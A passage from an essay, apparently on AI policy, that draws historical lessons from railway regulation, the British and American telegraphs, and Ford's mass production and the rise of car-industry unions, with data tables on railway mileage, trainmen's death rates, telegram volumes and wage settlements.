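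Modelling AI policy on the Inflation Reduction Act would be risky, because subsidies for good uses, with few penalties for bad ones, would enlarge the industry that causes the harm. Even in energy, clean sources have only partly replaced fossil fuels. Jasny and colleagues note that the United States became the world's largest exporter of oil and liquefied natural gas in 2023, while its wind and solar power were growing. In AI, a hospital could sometimes choose a small translation model instead of a general-purpose one, but it would still need rules on errors and patients' data.

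Campaigners may also find it harder to build a case like the one against ExxonMobil, whose public statements contradicted its own scientists. Amodei and other heads of AI companies warn about the dangers themselves. A company could still hide the results of a particular safety test, but "they knew" is a weaker accusation against people who said so in public. A campaign for better hospital interpreting would have to explain why warnings are not enough, and ask for limits on the supplier as well as a better service.

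## Railways: what was promised, what was built, and who made them safe and fair

In 1832, two years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened, a young French mining engineer called Michel Chevalier published a plan to reconcile Europe and the Middle East. Chevalier, who edited the newspaper of the Saint-Simonian movement, wrote that the Mediterranean would become "the matrimonial bed of the East and the West." *Michel Chevalier* (Drolet, 2018) describes a planned network of railways, rivers, canals and shipping routes joining the Mediterranean ports to the capitals of Europe, with more than 60,000 kilometres of track. Chevalier expected it to revive countries such as Spain, raise the living standards of the poorest and wear away prejudice.

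Later that year, a French court jailed Chevalier and Enfantin for offences against public morality. Chevalier broke with the group. The government released him early and let him go to the United States to study industry and transport. He later became a professor and a senator, and argued that France needed state support to build its railways.

Two other Saint-Simonians, the brothers Émile and Isaac Pereire, did more of the building. They persuaded bankers to back Paris's first passenger railway, which opened in 1837 and ran to Saint-Germain. In 1852 they founded a bank, the Crédit Mobilier, which sold securities to the public and invested in railways in France, Spain, Austria and Russia. They lost control of it in 1867.

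The vision gave these men a common purpose, but under a law of 1842 the French state also chose the main routes and paid for much of the construction. Britain had no comparable group of visionaries, yet by 1850 it had more than three times as much railway as France, so countries evidently didn't need a grand vision to build railways.

Chevalier also believed that better transport would reduce the distance between classes. Drolet objects that the Saint-Simonians wanted people to rise according to their ability, which is not the same as equality, and left them to do so mostly on their own. Their plan covered train routes at length but included little about what poor passengers could do if the fare was too high.

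### Ten thousand miles on paper

British promoters offered investors something simpler, a dividend of about 10 percent. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, uses the number of miles of railway Parliament approved each year to trace the mania that followed.

| Year | Miles approved | Miles open |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 |
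| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 |
| 1850 | 8 | 6,621 |

According to UK Parliament, promoters brought more than 700 railway bills in 1846, and the committees that examined such bills needed temporary wooden rooms outside Westminster. Parliament approved about 9,770 miles of railway from 1844 to 1848, but the network grew by only a little over half that, about 5,300 miles, between 1843 and 1852. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, or about 7 percent of national income, when the national government spent about £50 million in total. Odlyzko notes that about twice as many people were building railways that year as were serving in the British Army.

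Investors did badly. An index of railway share prices fell 64 percent, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares that rose from £50 to £120 and then fell to £20.

Odlyzko's figures show how the profits disappeared. Official projections for the new lines promised a return of about 7 percent, already less than investors hoped for. Promoters expected running costs to take 40 percent of revenue, so a line costing £100 needed revenue of £11.67 a year to earn £7. In practice, construction cost about 50 percent more than planned, revenue was 30 to 40 percent lower, and running costs took half of it. The line would therefore have cost £150, taken in about £7.60 a year and kept £3.80, a return of 2.5 percent, when government bonds paid about 3 percent.

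Investors had heard many warnings, but Odlyzko argues that the most influential critics warned of the wrong danger and may even have encouraged people to invest. They said railway building would starve the rest of the economy of money, when the greater risk to shareholders was that too few people would use the new lines. According to the research website Railway Mania, investors were not naive, and most of the money came from experienced people who expected recent profits to continue. They had some reason to, since the smaller mania of the 1830s had paid off (Odlyzko, 2010, *This time is different*).

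Investors lost money, but the country kept the track. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planners would probably have built a less efficient network, because few people in the 1840s understood what railways were good for. An exciting vision of the future can therefore lead people to build something useful even when it misleads investors.

Not everyone had a say in how the railways were built and run. Landowners did, because companies needed Parliament's permission to take their land. Oxford and Cambridge universities obtained special clauses that let them control students' trips to London. The labourers who built the lines had much less influence. At least 32 men died building the Woodhead Tunnel through the Pennines between 1839 and 1845. In 1846 a parliamentary committee proposed making railway companies pay for deaths and injuries during construction, but Parliament did not act on it.

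### A penny a mile

Traders and passengers had already found that a railway could overcharge them. The first line between two towns usually took the best route, and its owners could cut fares until a rival gave up, then raise them again. James Morrison, a wealthy draper and member of parliament, explained this to the House of Commons in 1836 and asked Parliament to keep the power to revise charges, but it did not do so.

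*Railway regulation in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) describes the complaints that followed. In 1839 traders petitioned against the London and Birmingham Railway. In 1842 a commuter called Langford pointed out that he paid 2 shillings for a journey that would cost 1 shilling and 8 pence as two tickets. The company agreed to change its fares, but said it had already decided to do so.

William Gladstone, the minister responsible for trade and a future prime minister, wanted the government to have stronger powers over the railways. An 1844 select committee's proposals would have let the government buy any new line after 15 years, or cut its fares if profits passed a set level, according to the text reprinted by the Victorian Web. The companies fought the bill that followed. Gladstone wrote in his diary that "the proceedings of the Railway People" had angered him.

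The Railway Regulation Act of 1844 let the government cut fares only after 21 years, and only on new lines that earned more than 10 percent. By 1865 railways were earning about 4 percent, partly because of overbuilding during the mania, so the limit on profits was useless.

The act gave poorer passengers more practical benefits. Many had travelled in open wagons, and nine died in 1841 when a Great Western train hit a landslip at Sonning. The *Railway Regulation Act, 1844*, in the Irish Statute Book, required the companies it covered to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday. The train had to average 12 miles an hour, give third-class passengers seats and shelter, and charge them no more than a penny a mile. That was still expensive, since a 50-mile trip cost 4 shillings and 2 pence when many farm labourers earned about 10 shillings a week.

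Few of those passengers could vote, and no mass movement had demanded the trains. A determined minister secured them, with help from merchants who complained. This supports the view that somebody had to force the companies to act, but it was not always an organised public.

### Eleven weeks after Armagh

The government gained some powers over safety in the 1840s, including the inspection of new lines, but once a line was open it relied mainly on advice. Inspectors investigated accidents and recommended precautions, which companies could ignore.

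On 12 June 1889 an excursion train full of Sunday school children and their families left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and stalled near the top of a hill. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), a transcript of the official report, records that the driver had expected 13 vehicles and got 15. Railway staff uncoupled the last ten so the engine could take the train over the hill in two parts. Those ten rolled back about a mile and a half and hit the next train. The report counted 78 dead by 8 July, while The Irish Times' *A runaway disaster* gives a final toll of 88.

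The train's brakes stopped working on any carriages that staff disconnected from the engine. Automatic brakes, already in use elsewhere, would have come on. The company also kept trains apart by time, so the second train left about 20 minutes after the first without anyone knowing whether the line was clear. Under the block system, a signalman lets a train into a section of track only after the previous one has left it. *HC Deb 15 July 1889 vol 338 cc392-3*, from Parliament's official record, shows that the company used this system on 23 of its 518 miles. The minister, Michael Hicks Beach, admitted that the government had "no power to enforce" another precaution it recommended, a guard with a brake at the tail of every train.

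His first bill would also have dealt with level crossings and the couplings between carriages and wagons, but it met what he called "very large and persistent opposition", according to Hansard for 23 July. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August and covered only the block system, the linking of points with signals, and continuous brakes on passenger trains. These measures mainly protected passengers. Coupling accidents mainly killed railway workers, who waited until 1900 for a law aimed at their accidents, though labour members of parliament had backed the 1889 bill.

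A year after the Armagh disaster, the government had still not issued the brake order to the company involved, though Hansard records a promise to do so soon. The companies eventually complied, and serious accidents caused by poor brakes stopped. Inspectors had spent years describing what a safer railway required, and the deaths at Armagh made it much harder for companies to refuse, so the change came without anyone needing to imagine a new society.

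### Farmers, grain and the courts

American promoters had made larger promises. The historian Richard White told Thompson (2025), in *AI Could Be the Railroad of the 21st Century. Brace Yourself*, that the transcontinental lines were supposed to bring competition, individual fulfilment and small farming. The lines produced large corporations instead. The government lent the railroads money and gave them land, while their promoters took profits and left shareholders and bondholders with the losses. Two of the railroads later bought a steamship company that was undercutting them, to raise its rates.

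Many farmers depended on a single line and could pay more to send grain a short distance than big shippers paid to send it much farther. The Grange, a farmers' society founded in 1867, had about 850,000 members at its peak in 1875. In the early 1870s Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin passed the "Granger laws", which limited what railroads or grain warehouses could charge. The historian George Miller found that, despite the name, merchants in river towns who were losing trade to Chicago and other rail centres did much of the lobbying.

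A Chicago warehouse firm, Munn and Scott, challenged Illinois's limits on storage charges. In Munn v. Illinois (1877), the Supreme Court ruled against the firm by seven votes to two, holding that the public may regulate a business in which it has an interest. The Court upheld state limits on railroad rates at the same time. But Minnesota and Wisconsin had already repealed their strictest laws under pressure from the railroads, and Iowa followed in 1878, so the rulings did not help much in those states.

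In 1886 the Court also ruled that states could not regulate journeys across state lines. Congress responded with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required "reasonable and just" rates, banned secret discounts for favoured shippers and created the Interstate Commerce Commission to hear complaints. Some railroad managers welcomed federal rules, because price wars and discounts were costing them money. The courts then weakened the commission, and in 1897 the Supreme Court decided that it had no power to set rates. Congress gave it that power in 1906, more than thirty years after farmers and merchants had won the first state laws.

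### Couplers and brakes

The same commission helped railroad workers sooner than it helped shippers. Workers had to step between freight cars to join them while one was moving, and climb along the roofs turning brake wheels by hand to stop a train. Automatic couplers and air brakes could remove most of this work, and Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and former state railroad commissioner, spent years campaigning for them. The whole country learned how dangerous the work was from the commission's first accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890. President Benjamin Harrison compared the trainmen's danger to "that of a soldier in time of war".

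Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act on 2 March 1893. It made both devices compulsory but gave companies five years to fit them, and the companies later got more time. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2022) takes the delay as a sign of industry's overwhelming power. The unions had some power too, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993) credits them with strong support for safety laws.

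Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives death rates for American trainmen before and after the act. The row for other causes is the total minus coupling and braking.

| Deaths per 1,000 trainmen a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking, including falls from cars | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| Other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
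| All causes | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |

Deaths from coupling fell by 55 percent between 1889 and 1901, and deaths from braking by 38 percent. Coupling injuries fell even faster, from about 13 per thousand railroad employees in 1893 to fewer than 3 in 1901. But the overall death rate fell only 14 percent, because trainmen died more often in other ways. Over the same years the rate for British trainmen fell by almost half, from 4.26 to 2.21.

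The law doesn't explain all of the fall in coupling and braking deaths. Aldrich notes that companies began fitting the equipment after 1888 because it also made them more productive. By 1891 between 75 and 80 percent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to Stanford University's *Corporate and business organization*, a set of notes to White's history of the railroads. More than half of the fall in coupling deaths had happened by 1895, three years before the law's first deadline. But part of that early fall was probably temporary, because 1895 followed a severe depression and accidents tend to fall when traffic is light.

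Automatic couplers were harder to introduce than brakes, and about a quarter of railroad equipment had them when the act passed. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, and a new coupler did little for a worker who had to join it to an old one. So each company had a reason to wait for the others, much as each resident in the invented town had a reason to stay at home. A common deadline solved that problem. Aldrich calls the campaign for these devices the century's most successful effort to make work safer, but does not divide the credit between the law and the companies' own interest.

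Aldrich thinks that later laws on compensation mattered far more to workplace safety in general. Around 1900, the families of about half of all workers killed on the job got nothing. A federal law of 1908 made it easier for railroad workers to sue, and the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Once deaths became expensive, managers began to look for dangers that no law had listed. Death rates among railroad employees fell steadily after 1910.

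### A railway by decree

Russia's government had a grand vision for its railway and was accountable to almost nobody. It began the Trans-Siberian Railway in 1891 to settle Siberia, hold its Pacific territory and trade with China. Sergei Witte, the finance minister, predicted that the line would draw Asian trade away from the Suez Canal. Soldiers and convicts worked on it alongside hired labourers. Trains could reach the Pacific through Manchuria by 1903, but the route entirely on Russian soil was not finished until 1916. The government first expected to spend about 350 million roubles, but by 1913 it had spent more than a billion.

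The railway did carry several million peasants to new land. It also extended Russian power into Manchuria, which helped bring on a disastrous war with Japan in 1904. Siberian farmers had less influence over freight rates than the Grangers had. From 1896 until shortly before the First World War, the government added a surcharge to the grain they sent west, to protect landowners in European Russia. Many of the farmers switched to making butter.

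### What a fair railway looked like

Advocates of a positive vision can rightly point out that the reformers had visions too. In 1874 the Grange declared that farmers needed the railroads and wanted to work with them, but opposed companies that robbed people of a fair return. In Britain, William Galt proposed in an 1843 pamphlet that the state run the railways as it ran the new penny post. Galt cited an experiment on one line as evidence that fares could fall by two-thirds without causing losses. In 1892 the People's Party, which grew out of American farmers' protests, demanded public ownership of the railroads.

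Parliament did not nationalise Britain's railways until after the Second World War, and Congress never adopted the People's Party's plan for permanent public ownership. The reformers won less ambitious measures, such as roofed carriages with seats and published rates. These were easy to describe, and officials could check whether a company had provided them.

It is harder to say whether these pictures made people join. The Grange also offered its members dances, lectures and cheaper goods through bulk buying, the sort of private benefits Olson thought organisations needed. Some farmers may have joined to get cheaper goods and remained members because of the politics.

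The railway record gives most support to the view that a vision helps. Inspectors had described a safe railway in their reports for years without persuading the companies to act, so the vision was not sufficient. But it gave Hicks Beach something specific to put before Parliament within weeks of Armagh. The record also supports the critics on adoption, since the railways made many of these changes only when someone could compel them. None of the laws depended on a world war or a revolution, but they did depend on who could make it hard for the companies to refuse. This is why brakes to protect British passengers came before couplings to protect British railwaymen.

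## The telegraph: one promise, two outcomes

Enthusiasts promised even more for the telegraph than for railways. In 1847 one American, quoted in Du Boff's *The Telegraph in Nineteenth-Century America*, expected it to produce "Harmony among Men and Nations". People in Britain made much the same promises. But the British Post Office bought out the country's telegraph companies in 1870, while a private company, Western Union, dominated American telegraphy for the rest of the century.

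### A bond of perpetual peace

In August 1858 ships finished laying a cable under the Atlantic, and Queen Victoria sent her congratulations to President James Buchanan. Her 98-word message took sixteen and a half hours to transmit, according to Cookson's *The Transatlantic Telegraph Cable*. A steamer would have taken perhaps twelve days. Buchanan replied that he hoped the cable would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations", as quoted by Mystic Stamp. New York fired a 100-gun salute and, according to *1858 Atlantic Cable New York Celebration*, declared 1 September the official day of celebration.

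The cable failed within weeks. Salem Press' *Great Events from History* attributes the failure to poor insulation and puts the number of messages the cable carried at about 300. Engineers completed a lasting connection in July 1866, and the queen called it "an additional bond of union", according to History Today's *The Atlantic Cable*.

The telegraph's promise of peace had meanwhile failed within the United States. Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry* reports that American companies had more than 21,000 miles of wire by 1851, including lines from the Midwest to New Orleans. The North and South still went to war ten years later.

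The promised harmony was also narrower than it sounded. Scientific American's *The Atlantic Cable Laid* opened its tribute with "All hail to Anglo-Saxon genius!" Picker's *Threads across the Ocean* describes the cable, which ran by way of Ireland and Canada, as an imperial project that people celebrated as a sign of Anglo-Saxon superiority.

James Carey, an American scholar of communication, argued that this language was useful to business. Preachers and promoters spoke of the telegraph as a way to spread Christianity and unite humanity, which made a new kind of private monopoly look like part of a moral cause. Carey thought an anonymous writer of the 1850s described a proposed line to India more accurately. That writer mentioned the moral benefits, but also expected the line to make money and "strengthen British rule".

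The historian Richard John, author of *Network Nation*, gives politics a larger role. In *The Richard John Interview* (Press, 2011), he pointed out that telegraph managers largely ignored the grand promises. New York passed a law in 1848 to stop any one company from using its patents to gain too much power, and other states copied it. Companies then had to compete for business and satisfy impatient investors, so they concentrated on customers who could pay well. As late as 1880, the president of Western Union said openly that he had no intention of serving ordinary people, who could post a letter instead. This suggests that he did not rely on talk of universal brotherhood to protect his company.

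Samuel Morse's early career also complicates Carey's argument. The American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Federal Regulation of the Media* (2024) reports that Morse promised in 1838 that the telegraph would make "one neighborhood of the whole country", and then tried to sell his patent to Congress, which turned him down in 1844. Supporters of a public telegraph could use the same promise as easily as supporters of a private one.

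### "I shall not be home to dinner"

In 1856 British chambers of commerce, led by Edinburgh's, began campaigning for the state to buy the telegraphs. The fullest account of what followed is *The British State Telegraphs* (Meyer, 1907), which an American opponent of public ownership wrote from official papers. Merchants complained of high prices, delays, and offices that were far from the centre of town and closed too early. In 1865 the telegraph companies angered them further by jointly withdrawing a cheap rate between large cities. By 1868 a 20-word telegram cost a shilling for up to 100 miles, two shillings for more than 200, and at least three to Ireland.

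Newspapers had a different grievance. The companies ran a news service and sold it to the papers, which thought the price fair but wanted to choose their own news. In April 1868 *The Economist* wrote that probably no other business in the kingdom was so "cordially disliked by the press".

Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official, supplied the vision. He wanted people to send millions of messages such as "I shall not be home to dinner" and "I will bring down some fish". In Belgium, where the state ran the telegraph, people sent one telegram for every 37 letters, compared with one for every 121 in the United Kingdom. When Belgium halved its price, traffic rose by 85 percent. Scudamore paid less attention to the losses Belgium made on its cheap domestic telegrams.

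Robert Grimston, who chaired the largest of the companies, warned in a letter to the press, *The Government and the Telegraphs*, that officials would be able to monitor people's messages, as he said they did abroad. But the government offered the companies twenty times their annual profits, and most of the bill's opponents came to support it while a committee was still examining it. Parliament authorised the purchase in 1868, and in 1869 it provided the money and gave the Post Office a monopoly. Public pressure had made the owners sell, but on generous terms. Scudamore had first estimated the cost at about £2.4 million, but the government eventually paid about £8 million, including compensation to railway companies for their rights over the wires on their land.

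The Post Office took over early in 1870 and charged a shilling to send 20 words anywhere in the country. London had 95 telegraph offices in 1869 and 334 a year later. Scudamore had correctly predicted a large increase in messages, which rose from about 6.5 million in 1869 to more than 19 million in 1874–75.

He was wrong about the profits. The telegraphs covered the interest on their debt in only six of the next 36 years, and by 1906 the shortfall had reached about £4.5 million. New lines and improvements cost about £1.7 million, though Scudamore had expected to spend £200,000. Newspapers had used their influence over the bill to get very low rates of a shilling for 100 words at night and twopence for each copy sent to a further address. In 1893 the minister in charge put the loss on press telegrams at £300,000 a year or more. Clubs that took racing results paid the same low rates, so taxpayers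 subsidised betting.

Meyer's main complaint is that politicians took control from managers. Telegraph workers could vote, and they pressed members of parliament for higher pay. Between 1880–81 and 1884–85 the wage bill rose by about £220,000, while revenue rose by £150,000.

Customers also had supporters in Parliament. In 1883 Charles Cameron, an MP for Glasgow, persuaded the House of Commons to demand a sixpenny telegram against the government's wishes. He called any profit beyond the interest on the debt a tax on knowledge. The new rate, sixpence for 12 words including the address, began in October 1885. The number of messages rose from 33 million in 1884–85 to 50 million two years later, while the surplus over running costs fell by two-thirds.

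Scudamore had said in the 1860s that he expected a sixpenny rate within a few years, and Meyer thinks the expectations he raised were largely responsible for the Commons vote. If so, this is good evidence that a vision can help, because Scudamore's forecast gave a politician something specific to demand fifteen years later, and Parliament could force the Post Office to provide it. Meyer counts the resulting losses as a failure, but Parliament had chosen low prices over profit. A fairer criticism is that labourers who never sent a telegram may have helped to pay for other people's telegrams, including those carrying racing results.

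### Western Union and its newspapers

The United States government briefly owned a telegraph too. The Post Office ran Morse's first line, and in 1846 the postmaster general warned Congress that it would be unsafe to let private owners run such a powerful instrument without legal limits. Congress provided no money for a longer line, and a year later the Post Office leased out the one it had, according to Broadband Breakfast.

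Private companies then competed hard. On the route between New York and Buffalo, new rivals drove prices down by more than half. But a message from Boston to St. Louis could pass through five companies, and none took responsibility if it arrived garbled. Mergers solved that problem but also let the surviving companies charge more. Nonnenmacher reports that in 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two big competitors, which gave it over 90 percent of the market.

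Western Union stayed on much better terms with newspapers than its British counterparts had. It had an exclusive contract with the Associated Press, which supplied news to member papers. According to Revolutions in Communication's *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, Western Union charged the agency far less than any competitor could hope to pay, and the agency protected Western Union from criticism in the press. *News Over the Wires*, Blevins's notes on Menahem Blondheim's history of the subject, reports that some critics wanted the government to take over the Associated Press as well. They had to make their case while many newspapers depended on the alliance they were attacking.

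Congress responded to the monopoly at once but cautiously, with an 1866 law that encouraged new companies to enter the market. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, grants that the law is easy to dismiss as weak, but calls the debate a bold response to a monopoly of unprecedented size. From then until 1890, reformers introduced more than seventy bills to set up a government telegraph, either by creating a competitor to Western Union or by buying the company. Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost all legislation that threatened it, and the few rules that passed either helped the company or went unenforced.

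Competition didn't restrain Western Union for long either. Jay Gould, a financier who called himself an opponent of monopoly, created a rival company in 1874 and used it to win control of Western Union in 1881. Some economists concluded that the telegraph was a "natural monopoly", which the government should regulate rather than break up.

Hochfelder (2000), in *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement*, credits the reformers with pressing Western Union into improving its service. The average price of a message also fell, from about $1.05 in 1868 to 39 cents in 1878 (Hopkins and Bond, *Scientific American Reference Book*) and to about 30 cents by 1900. Competition from Gould and equipment that could send several messages along one wire at once probably explain much of that fall. Even at the lower prices, Western Union kept 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit.

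John says the American telegraph began to serve the whole population in 1910. Western Union had by then dominated the industry for 44 years. The telephone company AT&T had bought control of Western Union the year before and revived it. Also in 1910, Congress passed the Mann–Elkins Act, which extended the railroad commission's authority to telegraph and telephone companies. AT&T gave up Western Union in 1913 under pressure from the Justice Department.

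### Telegrams per person

The two countries used the telegraph about equally per person just before Britain nationalised it. The table compares Meyer's British totals with Western Union's, which come from Nonnenmacher and, for 1869, from FRED's *Number of Messages Sent, Western Union Telegraph Company for United States*. The rates per person are these totals divided by each country's population. The later British figures are for years ending in March.

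| Year | Messages in the UK | Per person | Western Union messages | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | 6.5 million | 0.2 | 7.9 million | 0.2 |
| 1880 | 26.5 million | 0.8 | 29.2 million | 0.6 |
| 1890 | 62.4 million | 1.7 | 55.9 million | 0.9 |
| 1900 | 90.4 million | 2.2 | 63.2 million | 0.8 |

Western Union's competitors sometimes carried more than a tenth of American traffic, but not enough to close the gap in 1900. Most of that gap opened after 1880, and the biggest jump in British use followed the sixpenny rate of 1885. Public ownership mattered partly because it later let Parliament overrule the people running the service on price, while American customers had no comparable way to overrule Western Union.

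Other factors explain some of the gap. American telegrams often travelled much farther, which made them more expensive. Americans also adopted the telephone faster, and a local call could replace a telegram. Hochfelder argues that Britain's state telegraph held back the telephone there, so part of Britain's lead in telegrams may reflect its slower adoption of the telephone.

### What two countries can and cannot show

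The most striking political difference was in the press. British newspapers expected to gain from nationalisation and joined the merchants in demanding it, while in the United States the Associated Press stood to lose its cheap rates. Both main British parties had also committed themselves to the purchase before anyone examined Scudamore's figures closely, and the government could take the bill through the Commons. American reformers needed the support of both houses of Congress and the president, so Western Union could stop them by winning over any one of the three.

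The future users of a cheap telegraph did little of the campaigning in either country. Scudamore found that the heaviest users were stockbrokers, shipping agents, fruit merchants and betting men. John notes that early telegraph customers organised easily because they knew one another and could all object to the same price. Families who might one day send everyday messages had no such connection. The British campaign therefore succeeded through existing users who wanted better terms, although Scudamore justified it by describing how everyone else would use the telegraph.

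Britain and the United States heard the same promises about peace and progress, so those promises can't explain why only Britain nationalised the telegraph. They may still have mattered in both countries, perhaps by attracting investors or persuading Congress to pay for Morse's first line. The effect of Scudamore's more specific vision is harder to judge, because American reformers could point to the British service after 1870 and still failed. That suggests a good example was not enough, but two countries are too few to tell whether the newspapers, the lobbying or the form of government made the difference.

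Belgium and Switzerland also had state telegraphs with low prices and heavy use, which is some evidence that the British result wasn't just chance. But public ownership alone doesn't guarantee public access. From the 1790s the French government ran a network of towers that passed messages by visible signals, and it barred even merchants from using the network.

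## Mass production: cheap cars, factory discipline and the union contract

Henry Ford's promises were easier to check than those of the telegraph's promoters because he stated them in dollars. He said that a car could be cheap enough for ordinary families and that high wages would pay for themselves.

In 1908 Ford settled on a single design, the Model T. His suppliers and machinists began making parts so precisely that nobody had to file them into shape, and his engineers rearranged the factory to bring the work to the workers. In April 1913 they tried a moving line for the magneto, which supplied the engine's spark. A company history, *The Moving Assembly Line Debuted at the Highland Park Plant*, reports that one worker had needed about 20 minutes to build a magneto. Splitting the job into 29 steps cut this to 13 minutes and eventually to five.

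On 7 October 1913 a winch dragged a chassis, the frame of a car, along a 150-foot line while 140 assemblers attached parts to it. Assembly time fell from 12 hours 30 minutes to under six hours, and within a year to 93 minutes of labour, according to HISTORY.com's *Moving assembly line debuts at Ford factory* (2010). The Henry Ford museum's *Ford Model T Assembly Line, Highland Park Plant, 1914* puts output in April 1914 at more than 1,200 chassis in eight hours.

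A Model T cost $950 in 1910, $600 in 1913 and $397 in 1921. Standard parts, specialised machines and higher output had cut the price by more than a third before the chassis assembly line could have had much effect. The line then reduced it further.

### Five dollars, with conditions

The new jobs were quick to learn but hard to bear. One labourer said that if he kept fitting nut number 86 for another 86 days, he would be a nut in the local asylum. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Raff and Summers, 1986) reports that Ford hired about 50,000 people in 1913 to keep fewer than 14,000 jobs filled, an annual turnover of 370 percent. On an average day, a tenth of the workforce was absent.

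On 5 January 1914 the Ford Motor Company announced that it would pay qualifying workers at least $5 for an eight-hour day, instead of about $2.34 for nine hours. A Model T had cost 256 days' pay at the old rate and 1913 price, and now cost 110. Even if every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have taken only about one in 18 of the cars the company made, which casts doubt on the popular story that Henry Ford raised wages so that his workers could buy his cars.

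At first only men over 22 could get the higher pay, with exceptions for younger men who supported families. Women did not get it, and the company soon required six months' service. Meyer's *The Five Dollar Day* (1981) explains that half the money counted as wages and half as "profits", which a worker received only if he met company standards at work and at home. About 150 inspectors visited workers' homes to look for drinking, gambling, dirt and a failure to save. By the middle of 1916 about 90 percent of the men with enough service qualified.

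Ford called the five-dollar day "one of the finest cost cutting moves we ever made", and Raff and Summers largely agree. The company had expected it to cost about half the year's profits, yet profits rose from $27 million in 1913 to $32 million in 1914. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40 to 70 percent, though new machinery may explain some of the increase. Turnover fell to 54 percent in 1914 and 16 percent in 1915, but the resulting savings on training covered only about 6 percent of the plan's cost. More of the gain probably came from harder work. A foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines."

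No union or law had made Ford pay more, but his workers had put pressure on him by quitting individually, which the economist John Commons called "a continuous unorganized strike". Ford's demand for workers had also risen, as in Acemoglu and Johnson's productivity bandwagon, and his workforce had grown from 450 in 1908 to about 14,000 in 1913. Even so, long queues for jobs had formed outside the plant before the raise, so he did not need to double wages to fill vacancies.

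Ford's high wages didn't last as well as his low car prices. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, while his minimum wage rose only to $6 a day. He raised it to $7 in 1929 but had cut it to $4 by 1932.

### The right to bargain

In March 1932, unemployed workers marched to Ford's River Rouge plant in Dearborn to ask for jobs and relief. Police and company guards shot at least four of them dead.

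Three years later Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, known as the Wagner Act after its sponsor, Senator Robert Wagner. It forbade employers to sack people for joining a union and required them to bargain with any union that most of their workers chose. It also created a labour board to hold union elections and hear complaints. Many companies expected the Supreme Court to strike the law down, and carried on as before.

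General Motors (GM) had been spying on union organisers. Georgetown University's *The Flint, Michigan, Sit-Down Strike (1936-37)* reports that GM spent $839,000 on detective work in 1934 alone. The average car worker took home about $900 in 1935, when the government put the minimum income a family of four needed at $1,600.

On 30 December 1936 members of the United Auto Workers (UAW) occupied GM plants in Flint, Michigan. They wanted GM to recognise the union and agree to a minimum wage scale, a way to handle grievances and protection from injury, according to HISTORY.com's *Sit-down strike begins in Flint* (2010). The assembly line had made each worker easy to replace, but it also let a small group stop production across the company by occupying a key building. A judge ordered the strikers to leave. Michigan's new governor, Frank Murphy, who had won office with labour's support, sent troops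 to keep order but refused to use them to clear the plants.

GM gave in after 44 days. According to *United Auto Workers*, a student site at Bryn Mawr College, GM recognised the union as the bargaining agent for the union's members in the plants on strike, promised not to deal with a rival there for six months, and agreed not to punish members. The strikers won two months before the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act, when no one could be sure the law would survive.

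Ford still refused to negotiate. On 26 May 1937 his guards beat union organisers who were handing out leaflets on an overpass at the Rouge plant. The leaflets, headed "Unionism, Not Fordism", asked for $8 for a six-hour day, when Ford was paying $6 for eight hours. The union, too, was offering workers a concrete picture of a better life. The UAW credits photographs of the beatings with winning it more public support.

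Ford also set up a company-backed union and claimed to pay more than unionised plants. *Ford-UAW Contract*, a reference article, calls the pay claim false, because Ford paid about 90 cents an hour while his two main rivals averaged about $1. In early 1941 the labour board ordered Ford to stop interfering with organising, according to HISTORY.com's *Ford signs first contract with autoworkers' union*. On 1 April workers walked out over the firing of several union members, shutting the Rouge plant. In the election that followed, 70 percent of Ford's workers voted for the UAW, according to The Henry Ford's *Men Voting in NLRB Election, Ford Rouge Plant, May 1941*.

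The contract that Ford signed in June matched the best wages in the industry. Time's *Labor* notes that he also granted a closed shop, which made union membership a condition of the job, and agreed to deduct union dues from pay. These terms dealt with the free-rider problem, since no worker could take the union wage without paying dues.

| Settlement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 1914 | About $2.34 for nine hours | $5 for eight hours, for those who qualified |
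| GM, 1937 | No recognition of the UAW | UAW bargains for its members in the plants on strike |
| Ford, 1941 | About 90 cents an hour, 10 cents behind rivals | Pay equal to the best in the industry, and a closed shop |
| GM, 1948 and 1950 | No company pension for hourly workers, and no automatic raises | Raises tied to prices and productivity, a $125 monthly pension and health insurance |

Fortune magazine called the 1950 agreement the "Treaty of Detroit". The Institute for Policy Studies' *The GM Strike* quotes the historian Nelson Lichtenstein as saying that GM in effect guaranteed workers a 20 percent rise in living standards over five years. MotorCities puts the cost to GM at $1 billion. In return, the company got five years of predictable labour costs.

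The union gave up a larger vision in return. During a 113-day strike in 1945 and 1946, its GM negotiator, Walter Reuther, had demanded a 30 percent raise with no increase in car prices and challenged the company to open its books if it couldn't afford the raise. GM refused. According to *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*, the union had tried to gain a voice in production and investment, but the later agreements limited its demands to wages and benefits.

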